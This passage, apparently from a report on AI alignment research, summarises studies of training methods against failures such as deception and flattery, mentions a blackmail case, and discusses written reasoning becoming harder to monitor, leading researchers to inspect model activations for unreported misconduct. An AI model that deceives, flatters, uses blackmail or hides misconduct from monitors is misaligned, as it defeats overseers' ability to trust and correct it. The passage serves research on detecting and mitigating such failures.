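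Training against specific tests can produce improvements that extend beyond them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, measuring progress on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Unlike in the blackmail case, each method had to improve several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, so a fix that suited only one test was less likely to score best. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures.

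Broader experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice data's success, since a method can improve results on every test in one study without changing behaviour in other situations.

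Lindsey also says that it is getting harder to learn a model's objective from its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team has therefore shifted towards inspecting a model's activations directly, both to detect misconduct that the model doesn't mention and to trace its causes.
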